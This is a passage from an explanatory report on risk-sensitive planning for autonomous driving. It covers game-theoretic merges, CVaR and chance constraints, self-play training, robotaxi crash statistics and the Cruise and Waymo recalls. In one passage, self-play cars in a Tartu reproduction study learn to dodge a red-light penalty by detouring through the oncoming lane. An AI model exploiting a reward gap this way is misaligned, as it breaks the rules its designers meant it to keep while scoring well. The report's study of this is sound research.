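| Cautious merge | 5 or 7, equally likely | 5 or 7, equally likely |

If the other driver fails to yield with probability $p$, the average loss is $2 + 20p$ for the assertive merge and 6 for the cautious one. A risk-neutral car therefore goes first when $p$ is below 20%.

But $p$ depends on what the car does. The other driver may brake on seeing the car accelerate, or close the gap on seeing it hesitate. If both drivers face the same costs, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the first driver goes and the second yields, and another in which they swap roles, so the costs alone don't determine who goes first. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys similar games for merges and for left turns across oncoming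 traffic.

### Exponential cost for two cars

Wang, Mehr and colleagues (2020), in *Game-theoretic planning for risk-aware interactive agents*, built a planner in which each car minimises the entropic risk of its own cost. They chose this measure because it keeps the calculation manageable. If the cars' motion is linear, their costs are quadratic and the noise is normally distributed, the equilibrium has an exact solution. Real driving breaks the first two conditions, so the planner solves a series of simplified games. The patent on the method, *Game-theoretic planning for risk-aware interactive agents* (2023), gives the steps:

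1. Start with a rough strategy for each car and simulate the paths that follow from it.
2. Near those paths, replace the equations of motion with linear ones and each car's cost with a quadratic one. The cost covers straying from the intended path, the effort of control and getting too close to the other car.
3. Solve this simpler game backwards from the last moment. The solution tells each car how to adjust its controls when either car departs from the expected path.
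4. Simulate the new strategies, taking a smaller step if the paths have moved too far, and repeat until the paths stop changing.

The result is an approximate equilibrium close to the starting paths, so a different first guess may change which car goes first.

Risk aversion matters in the simplified game because it makes a car leave a larger gap as the noise increases. A risk-neutral car would leave the same gap on ice as on a dry road, because noise adds the same amount to its average cost whatever the car does.

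### Mean plus half the parameter times the variance

For small risk parameters, entropic risk is close to a simpler formula, the one behind the risk-averse trader in the market-making studies. Write the parameter as $\theta$ and expand the exponential:

$$E[e^{\theta X}] \approx 1 + \theta E[X] + \frac{\theta^2}{2}E[X^2].$$

Taking the logarithm, with $\ln(1+z) \approx z - z^2/2$, and dividing by $\theta$ gives

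$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln E[e^{\theta X}] \approx E[X] + \frac{\theta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

If the other driver fails to yield 10% of the time, the assertive merge has a mean cost of 4 and a variance of 36, and the cautious merge has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1. Their approximate risks are $4 + 18\theta$ and $6 + 0.5\theta$, respectively.

| $\theta$ | Assertive, approximate | Assertive, exact | Cautious, exact | Exact choice |
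|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | Assertive |
| 0.01 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 6.00 | Assertive |
| 0.05 | 4.90 | 5.17 | 6.02 | Assertive |
| 0.10 | 5.80 | 6.94 | 6.05 | Cautious |

The exact measure switches to the cautious merge at a $\theta$ of about 0.077, but the approximation does not switch until 0.114. The assertive merge has one rare, very bad outcome, and variance does not capture the skew this creates. The approximation is therefore least reliable for rare, severe outcomes, the risks that matter most in traffic.

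Large parameters cause a different problem. If the cost is the square of a position error with variance $W$, its entropic risk is

$$-\frac{1}{2\theta}\ln(1-2\theta W),$$

which becomes infinite when $\theta$ reaches $1/(2W)$. Every manoeuvre then looks infinitely bad, a condition known as "neurotic breakdown". The planner in the patent halves $\theta$ until the problem goes away. But doubling the noise variance halves the largest workable $\theta$, so this repair can make the car less risk-averse just when its surroundings become less predictable.

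### Who yields, and how long it takes

In a simulated crossing where the cost functions did not determine which car went first, two cars with the same risk parameter each yielded about half the time. When one car was more risk-averse than the other, it yielded more often.

Wang and colleagues compared their planner with a risk-averse car that treats the other car as an obstacle that never reacts. A project poster by Mehr and Sadigh (2024), *Risk-Aware Planning and Control for Safety-Critical Human-CPS*, reproduces the average times in seconds for the second car:

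| Scene and second car's risk parameter | With the game | Without the game |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, −5 (risk-seeking) | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Merge, 5 (risk-averse) | 3.98 | 4.20 |
| Roundabout, −10 (risk-seeking) | 6.86 | 9.65 |
| Roundabout, 0 (risk-neutral) | 7.09 | 14.07 |
| Roundabout, 10 (risk-averse) | 9.00 | 16.37 |

At the roundabout, risk aversion added about two seconds to the game planner's time, while ignoring the other driver's reactions added about seven. In the merge, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The safety evidence is the distance between the cars, which is a weaker measure than a collision rate.

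No human drivers took part, and each simulated car knew the other's risk parameter. The patent proposes that cars exchange these parameters by radio, which a human driver can't do. A manufacturer could also gain by having its cars report a low value, since the less cautious car tends to go first. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022) instead estimates a driver's risk parameter from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking or keeping to the slow lane.

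### Stating a probability instead of a penalty

If a planner uses a collision penalty, its designer must choose the size of the penalty. *Chance-Constrained Iterative Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Shimizu and Chen, 2022) instead uses chance constraints, which let the designer set the probability with which safety requirements must hold. Each car must stay at least 3 metres from the others, and clear of obstacles, with a probability of 95% at every time step. The algorithm increases the penalty for violating a constraint until the planned paths satisfy it.

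With normally distributed errors, the constraint becomes a safety margin of 1.645 standard deviations. If the error in the distance between two cars has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the margin is about 0.8 metres, and the planner aims for a total gap of about 3.8 metres.

Zhong and colleagues ran 100 noisy trials in each of three scenes and counted those in which the cars met every constraint throughout:

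| Planner | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, 95% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 13% | 6% | 19% |
| Fixed penalty of 400 | 35% | 65% | 32% |

A 95% limit produced success rates of about 50% partly because it applies to each time step separately. The merge has 20 steps, and if violations were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Guaranteeing 95% for the whole manoeuvre could require 99.75% at each step. The planner's linear approximations also understated the danger, since the constraint that failed most often in each scene did so in 16 to 18 trials out of 100, when the limit allows five. These violations aren't necessarily crashes, because two cars can pass within 3 metres of each other without touching.

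The best figure in the table, 65%, is for the heavy penalty at the intersection. In the path planned with that penalty, only one of the three cars crossed and the other two turned back.

### Modelling a human driver

Entropic risk and chance constraints describe how an engineer wants a car to behave. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) uses cumulative prospect theory to predict how people behave, because it reflects how they misjudge probabilities. The paper also limits how deeply agents reason about each other. A level-1 agent assumes that the other agent will probably accommodate it, and a level-2 agent assumes that the other is at level 1.

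With the paper's probability-weighting parameter, an agent treats a 90% chance that the other agent yields as only 59%, and a 10% chance as 20%. Level-1 agents, which expect others to yield, therefore become more cautious, while level-2 agents, which expect others to push ahead, become bolder.

Tian and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each pairing. Prospect theory raised the success rate when two level-1 agents met, but lowered it when two level-2 agents or agents of different levels met. So adding human risk attitudes to a model doesn't always make its agents safer.

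The agents were simulated people leaving a room through separate doors, not drivers. A companion algorithm inferred their rewards from 100 recorded pairs of paths. The inferred rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.54 for a risk-neutral method. But the algorithm assumes the same model that generated the paths, which gives it an advantage in this test. Tian and colleagues left real driving data to future work.

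### Drivers trained on the worst outcomes

The planners above need equations for how cars move and what drivers want. A learning agent can instead learn a driving policy from simulated traffic. Distributional reinforcement learning suits this task because a crossing usually ends either well or very badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) gives this as its reason for using CVaR, since an average combines both kinds of outcome into one number.

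However, CVaR at the 95% level averages only the worst 5% of outcomes. If all crashes have the same cost, it can't distinguish a policy that crashes in 6% of runs from one that crashes in 60%. An agent that still crashes often needs some weight on the average outcome to learn which actions are less bad.

Using a tail measure also doesn't guarantee good results. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) compared seven algorithms on a simulated highway, intersection, roundabout and racetrack. One of the methods whose CVaR of cost stayed high for a long time was a risk-averse tree search.

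*Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (2026) trained five highway drivers that shared what they learned. Over 30 repetitions, the version with CVaR and a limit on the size of each update had the lowest accident rate and the highest return. But each driver trained in its own traffic, so the experiment shows the benefit of pooling experience and doesn't test how the drivers would react to each other on the same road.

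### Making the car that creates the danger correct it

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) trains several learning cars to merge on a road they share with each other and with simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers follow standard rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, with small random errors. The densest traffic has four or five cars of each kind.

The method tries to separate the car that is in danger from the car that caused the danger. If a car from the slip road cuts in, the driver behind it may face the greater risk although the merging car created it. During training, the program proceeds as follows:

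1. For each action a car could take, a generative model produces eight possible short futures for that car and the other learning cars.
2. A second model predicts the safety cost of each future, and the program averages the two worst. This is the tail risk, a 75% CVaR.
3. The program compares the tail risk of the car's actual action with that of a safer mix of actions. The excess, including the excess imposed on other cars, is the car's responsibility.
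4. If a proposed policy exceeds a car's safety limit, the program looks for a corrected policy that demands larger risk reductions from the cars with more responsibility. If it can't find a policy that passes its checks, it keeps the old one.

This addresses a weakness of agents that minimise only their own CVaR, which is that they ignore the losses they impose on others. But CVaR only guides the corrections, and the cars still maximise average reward and keep average cost under a limit. The estimate of the tail is also rough, because eight sampled futures would include an event with a 1% probability only about 8% of the time.

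Teng and colleagues tested three training runs with 100 episodes each at every traffic density. CARGO had 14% fewer crashes than the best of seven other methods in light traffic, 53% fewer in medium traffic and 56% fewer in dense traffic. The other methods differ from CARGO in many ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of CVaR. Also, 300 episodes are too few to study rare crashes, because even 300 episodes without a crash would show only that the crash rate was probably below 1%.

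Completing the merge was harder than avoiding a crash. In dense traffic with CARGO, all the cars on the slip road merged without a collision in 31% of episodes, compared with 18.7% for the best competitor. Many of the other episodes ended without a crash or a completed merge. CARGO also had the shortest merging time in dense traffic, but that figure covers only successful episodes, so it leaves out the cars that were still waiting.

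Coordination can reduce collisions too. *Trust-MARL* (2025) builds trust between vehicles into multi-agent learning. In the most demanding scenario when every car was automated, 2.5% of its merges led to a collision, compared with 5.2% under fixed rules and 4% for learning agents that didn't cooperate. A 2.5% collision rate would still be unacceptable on a real road.

### Three reasons for not knowing

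In the example, a 10% chance that the other driver won't yield could mean several things.

The uncertainty could come from chance in the road scene. Perhaps one driver in ten is looking elsewhere, or a sensor misreads the gap one time in ten. More training data would measure this chance better but wouldn't remove it. Risk measures are designed for this kind of uncertainty, and the noise in the planners of Wang and Zhong represents it.

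It could also reflect doubt about the model. Suppose five networks, trained separately, put the probability at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 30%. Their average is 10%, so a risk-neutral car would go first, but the disagreement suggests that the training data included few scenes like this one. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework for Safe and Robust* (2026) uses an ensemble of networks in this way to judge how reliable the policy is, and uses CVaR to account for the spread of outcomes. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. The trials by Zhong and colleagues don't test this kind of doubt, because their noise had the same distribution as the noise in the planner's model.

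The last possibility is that the car is unsure what the other driver will decide. If the other driver fails to yield 10% of the time when the car accelerates early and 30% when it hesitates, the assertive merge has an average penalty of 4 in the first case and 8 in the second. No single forecast is right, because the other driver's decision depends on how the car behaves. A game model can represent this dependence, and the car can reduce its uncertainty by signalling or by moving slightly and watching the response.

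A CVaR calculated from one pooled set of outcomes treats all three alike, so the car may wait when collecting more data or signalling earlier would have been better.

### The car that never goes

The merge game has another equilibrium, in which neither driver knows who will go first and both choose at random. In this equilibrium, caution makes conflicts much rarer but standoffs more common. Two risk-neutral drivers each go with probability 20%, so both go in 4% of meetings and both wait in 64%. If both are cautious, with a risk parameter of 0.1, each goes with probability 7.8%, so both go in only 0.6% of meetings but both wait in 85%.

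A hesitant car can also cause a collision behind it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the one in front abandons its merge and brakes hard. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covering 30 metres, and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide. Gentler braking would have given that driver time to respond. The danger comes mainly from abandoning the manoeuvre abruptly, and a planner that measures only the distance ahead won't account for it. CARGO's safety cost includes the time to collision with the nearest car behind as well as the nearest car in front.

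A cautious rule does not always ensure safety either. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), a conventional car-following rule was fairly safe but slow in some tests, and did badly on both safety and efficiency in complex traffic.

The usual reply is that designers can tune the level of risk. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that people in dense traffic accept some probability of entering another car's safety zone, and it lets its planner do the same. But a fixed setting that works on an empty road can leave a car stuck at rush hour. *DiffCVaR* (2026) therefore has a robot learn to adjust its risk level as it moves through a crowd. The study counts timeouts separately from collisions, so a robot can't get a good score by standing still. The drawback is that accepting more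 risk in a crowd means accepting it where conflicts are most frequent.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) ties the adjustment to doubt about the human driver instead. It requires the CVaR of the safety margin to exceed a basic minimum by

$$\kappa\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}-1\Big),$$

where $\beta$ approaches 1 as the car becomes surer what kind of driver it is facing. If $\kappa$ is 2 metres, the extra margin is 2 metres at $\beta = 0.5$, half a metre at 0.8 and almost nothing once the driver's type is clear. The car can start with small, cautious movements and commit when the response is clear. This avoids much of the waiting, but it depends on reading the driver correctly. A driver who slows down to let the car in and then speeds up again will meet it when its extra margin is smallest.

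## Self-play driving and the crash record of robotaxis

Designers made the game planners and the drivers trained on CVaR cautious by building caution into the objective or the constraints. A car can also learn caution through practice, if it encounters enough dangerous situations and loses reward whenever one ends badly. The best-known test of this idea uses no tail measure.

### A billion miles among copies

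*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator developed at Apple. One neural network controls every simulated car, cyclist and pedestrian, and learns by interacting with copies of itself, a method called self-play. Gigaflow runs 38,400 worlds, each with up to 150 of these road users. Training covered 1.6 billion km (a billion miles), or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. It cost less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 in total.

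Copies that all drove alike would have little to teach each other, so the program gives each agent its own randomly drawn reward weights. Reaching a waypoint earns 1, and a collision costs

$$\alpha + 0.1v,$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, a collision costs the most reckless agent 1 and the most cautious one 4. Running a red light costs between 0 and 1. Each agent knows its own weights but not its neighbours', so it has to be ready for a driver who ignores the lights. In addition, up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

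Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training. In CARLA, a car drives routes with hand-designed hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recorded real traffic.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 |

The researchers reviewed the collisions that remained in the two benchmarks based on real traffic. nuPlan had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and they blamed none on the policy. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights. Waymax had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They attributed 56% to the benchmark's own cars, which sometimes swerved into the policy's car, and 42% to scenarios that began with a collision in progress.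 They judged the other five avoidable and the policy's fault.

Each scenario lasts eight seconds, so the whole test amounts to 98 hours of driving, and the five avoidable collisions work out to about one every 20 hours. In a separate long test inside Gigaflow, the cars averaged 17.5 years and over 3 million km between incidents, counting any collision or departure from the road.

The Waymax scenarios are harder than ordinary driving, and perception errors or aggressive benchmark cars contributed to some of the five collisions. But the long test was unusually easy. All 50 cars on each map had the highest collision penalty. The researchers removed the random noise from the cars' motion, let them make 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side to the drivers. The 3 million km result therefore measures how rarely cautious copies of one driver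 hit each other. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that Americans average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but that figure comes from roads shared by many different drivers.

Later studies suggest that it matters whether planners train with drivers who behave differently from them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play for 100 billion agent steps and found that scale alone did not prepare them for traffic that follows a different model. It credits Gigaflow's varied rewards with largely solving this problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a little human driving data to self-play, because cars that learn only from each other can settle on conventions that people don't follow. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car in mixed traffic and found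 no consistent advantage for self-play.

### Can practice replace a risk measure?

Practice exposes an agent to more dangers, while a risk measure changes how it responds to those it has already encountered.

Gigaflow's agents maximise their average reward, and the published reward weights imply how much collision risk this objective allows. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second can take a gap now or reach its next waypoint ten seconds later. The discount factor is 0.999 per 0.3-second step, so waiting lowers the waypoint's value from 1 to about 0.967. If nothing else changes, even the most cautious agent should take the gap when the chance of a collision is below 0.033/4, or 0.8%. If the agents maximised 95% CVaR instead, the threshold would be 0.04%.

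Few passengers would accept one crash in every 120 such gaps to save ten seconds each time. The trained cars crash far less often than that, presumably because practice has taught them to find moves that are both quick and safe, so they rarely have to choose between speed and safety. When they do, the objective again affects which they choose.

Gigaflow does favour rare events in one respect, because it discards about 80% of its training samples, those in which an action turned out about as well as the network predicted. Each remaining sample makes up five times as large a share of the training data. This resembles the way Tail-Safe draws extra samples from the tail, but Gigaflow keeps outcomes that were better than predicted as well as those that were worse. The discarded samples would hardly have changed the policy, so the filter speeds up learning about rare events without making the agents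 risk-averse. Without the filter, the policy levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA tests.

A fair comparison would train two policies over the same simulated distance, one to optimize the average outcome and the other CVaR, and count their collisions among unfamiliar drivers. Nobody seems to have done this at Gigaflow's scale. The nearest evidence is in *CounterPlay* (2026), which further trains a self-play driver with adjustable style. Before this, the driver caused collisions in 3.75% of tests on its normal setting and 4.38% on its aggressive one. Continued training with PPO reduced these rates to 2.17% and 3.12%. The extra training reduced collisions more than switching from the aggressive to the normal setting did, although a style setting is not a risk measure.

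*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) combines the two approaches by fine-tuning a self-play planner with CVaR, on the grounds that averaging would dilute rare dangers. CVaR gives those dangers more weight, but we can't infer from this how many crashes it prevents after a billion miles of practice.

Neither approach helps with a danger that the reward omits. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with smaller networks and much less simulated driving. Their cars collided with other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow's but broke far more traffic rules. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to drive around it in the oncoming lane. This detour accounted for about 16% of the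 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. A CVaR agent would have had the same incentive, because the detour carried no red-light penalty even in the worst case.

### How many miles it takes

Researchers can count thousands of collisions in simulation, but the worst crashes on real roads are so rare that a company can drive for years without learning much about how often they happen.

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

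$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A million miles without a death shows only that a robotaxi fleet's death rate is probably below three per million miles, and that limit is hundreds of times the rate for human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, put the national rate at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024, and its early figures for 2025 were closer to 1.1. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than these, a company needs 250 to 270 million miles without a death.

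Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation reached nearly the same answer in 2016. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles, and calculated that 100 test cars driving around the clock would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Robotaxis have reached the smaller figure. Waymo, the largest US operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It still doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The simple rule also applies only if there have been no deaths. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the distance needed rises to about 400 million miles. The national rate is also a rough benchmark, because it includes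 motorways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same, but each software release can change it. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases to get enough data. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's past effect, but it is less informative about the latest release.

### Crashes by severity

Injuries are common enough to measure. Waymo (2026) published its latest comparison on 24 September, covering all 271.3 million miles. The rates are per million miles:

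| Crash severity | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The first row represents about three crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Even with so few crashes, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for a count of three extends only to about nine, less than a sixth of 58.

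Waymo made this comparison itself, using methods from peer-reviewed papers by its own researchers, and it publishes the underlying data. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways, and is weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most. It includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents ordinary traffic rather than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for those not reported to the police. It makes no such adjustment in the other rows, which probably favours the human drivers there. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, so the first row may omit a few of its serious crashes, which would favour Waymo.

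The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The rates were 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

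The two comparisons agree less well on individual cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS found a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Waymo's data on injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The studies count different crashes, and Waymo's extra weighting of busy districts may explain part of the difference.

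Neither set of data supports the worry that hesitant cars get hit from behind more often, though caution protects them less from the driver behind than from their own mistakes. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

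### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

Crash rates don't explain why a particular failure happened. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

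Cruise explained the second movement in the recall report it filed with NHTSA that November. The collision-detection software had wrongly registered a side impact, and the car was supposed to get out of the traffic lane after that kind of collision. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the car's cameras had captured the pedestrian's legs but that its software had not kept track of her.

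The car misperceived the situation, and the rule it followed as a result caused a second injury. The rule was a safety measure, because a car that stops in a live lane can cause another crash.

A risk-sensitive objective would probably have made no difference. Suppose the penalty is 1 for blocking the lane and 100,000 for dragging a person. An agent that minimises its average penalty should stay where it is if the chance of someone being under the car is above one in 100,000. If it minimises 95% CVaR instead, the threshold is one in 2 million. Either objective would have kept the car still if it had allowed for even slight doubt about what it had hit, but neither would have done so without that doubt.

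Cruise estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles, but its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver. Driving that far without such a collision would have ruled out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one in 1.7 million miles, so Cruise could not have found the problem in advance from road experience alone.

The company's response was a separate failure, which no training objective for the car could have prevented. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine.

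### Waymo and the school buses

In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, then drove past them while children could still have been crossing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a bad interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars waiting for a school bus then identified themselves as blocking it and drove on to clear the road.

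The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they no longer prioritized clearing the way over their duty to wait. By then the cars had received 12 citations, but none had hit anyone.

The fault was therefore in the rules and their order of priority, and a change in prediction exposed it. A risk-sensitive objective might have helped if it had included the chance of a child stepping out from behind the bus, since waiting takes only seconds. But the law already requires the car to wait, whatever the probability, and a firm rule is simpler and easier to check than a tail measure.

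The recall also shows how a fleet concentrates risk. A single update gave all 3,067 cars the same flaw, whereas a human driver's misunderstanding of the law on school buses affects only that driver. Like the ten agents that all used policy A, the cars could all fail in the same way.

School officials in Austin, Texas, pointed to at least three more cases after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). The officials had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving, and NHTSA demanded more details by 20 January, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

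Another case, on 12 January 2026, had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

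This time the human assistant supplied the wrong information. A planner could guard against such errors by allowing for the chance that an answer is wrong and waiting until its own cameras confirm it. A risk-sensitive objective could help here because it would give the unlikely error more weight. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

### What companies disclose about training

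Robotaxi companies disclose much more about crashes than about what their driving software is trained to optimise. Waymo publishes its mileage, crash list and statistical methods, and the recall report describes one rule and its place in the order of priorities. Neither the recall report nor Waymo's safety data gives the software's reward or loss function, the weight given to collisions, or whether training uses CVaR or any other measure of tail risk. Researchers at Waymo have published a method that combines imitation of human drivers with a reward that penalises collisions, but this doesn't show that the cars on the road use it.

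Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, by contrast, publish every reward weight, but they tested their policy only in simulation. The robotaxis with long road records have no published objective, so Waymo's low crash rate can't count as evidence for or against risk-sensitive training. That rate reflects the whole service, including the sensors, the rules, the remote assistants and the choice of streets.

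## Choosing a risk measure for each sector

Robotaxi companies don't disclose what their software optimises, so designers can't copy an objective with a good record on the road. They have to choose a measure by its properties:

| Measure | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Only the average and the spread | The difference between good and bad surprises |
| VaR | Enough data to locate one point in the tail | The size of losses beyond that point |
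| CVaR | Many episodes that reach the tail | Differences outside the tail |
| Entropic risk | A parameter suited to the size of the losses | Nothing, but a low parameter gives rare losses little weight |
| CPT | Several parameters fitted to human choices | What is safe, as opposed to what people prefer |
| Chance constraint | A precise definition of the bad event | How bad the event is |

VaR and chance constraints are the easiest to check afterwards, because a supervisor only has to count how often losses exceed the threshold. Checking CVaR also requires estimating the average size of those few losses.

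### How VaR can penalise diversification

Suppose an agent has 100 to lend. It can put it all into one bond that has a 4% chance of becoming worthless, or put 50 into each of two such bonds that default independently. Ignoring interest, both choices lose 4 on average.

| | One bond | Two bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 7.84% |
| Chance of losing everything | 4% | 0.16% |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 50 |
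| 95% CVaR | 80 | 51.6 |

The single bond looks riskless under VaR because its chance of default is below 5%. Splitting the money raises the chance of some loss to more than 5%, so VaR jumps to 50, even though losing everything becomes 25 times less likely. An agent that minimises VaR would put all its money in one bond.

CVaR can't make this mistake, because it is an average under the worst odds that the agent may assume. Let $Q$ be the odds that are worst for two positions together. Then

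$$\mathrm{CVaR}(X+Y) = E_Q[X] + E_Q[Y] \le \mathrm{CVaR}(X) + \mathrm{CVaR}(Y),$$

because $Q$ can't be worse for either position than the odds that are worst for that position alone.

Even CVaR is misleading if the designer applies it to the wrong loss. In *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning*, Di Castro, Oren and Mannor (2019) consider a gambler who wins or loses $1 with equal probability on each bet and must stop at zero. Over the next four bets, a gambler with $1 has a 62.5% chance of going bankrupt but can lose only $1, so the 95% CVaR is $1. A gambler with $5 can't go bankrupt in four bets but can lose $4, and the CVaR is $4. The richer gambler also has the higher variance, and so counts as riskier by either measure. Di Castro and colleagues instead measure the probability of bankruptcy within a set number of steps. A designer could do the same for a trading firm close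 to insolvency, or add the cost of bankruptcy to the loss.

### When a plan looks wrong halfway through

Suppose a grid operator faces a 5% chance of a storm and loses nothing without one. If the storm comes, the operator can either disconnect some customers immediately and lose exactly 60, or wait and lose 40 with probability 90% and 100 with probability 10%.

In the morning, the worst 5% of cases are those with a storm. Minimising the 95% CVaR of the day's loss therefore means minimising the average loss in a storm, and the best plan is to wait, which has an average loss of 46, compared with 60 for disconnecting. But if the storm arrives and the operator applies 95% CVaR again, only the worst 5% of the remaining outcomes count. Waiting then has a CVaR of 100 and disconnecting has a CVaR of 60, so the operator abandons the plan and disconnects. An operator who always disconnects in a storm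 has a morning CVaR of 60 instead of 46.

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of it is still optimal whatever has happened so far. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) points out that inconsistency can be so extreme that a decision-maker rates one cost as riskier than another today but is certain to reverse that ranking tomorrow.

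One repair keeps the original objective and adds the loss so far, $k$, to the agent's state. With $\eta$ fixed in the minimisation formula for CVaR, the agent minimises the average of

$$\max(k + \text{future loss} - \eta,\ 0).$$

It can solve this step by step like an ordinary problem, while an outer search finds the best $\eta$. In the storm example, $\eta = 40$ works. Waiting then exceeds $\eta$ by 6 on average and disconnecting exceeds it by 20, so the agent sticks to its plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) describes this fix as a change in the risk level. In its example, an agent starts by considering only the worst 10% of outcomes, then considers all outcomes once it reaches the bad branch.

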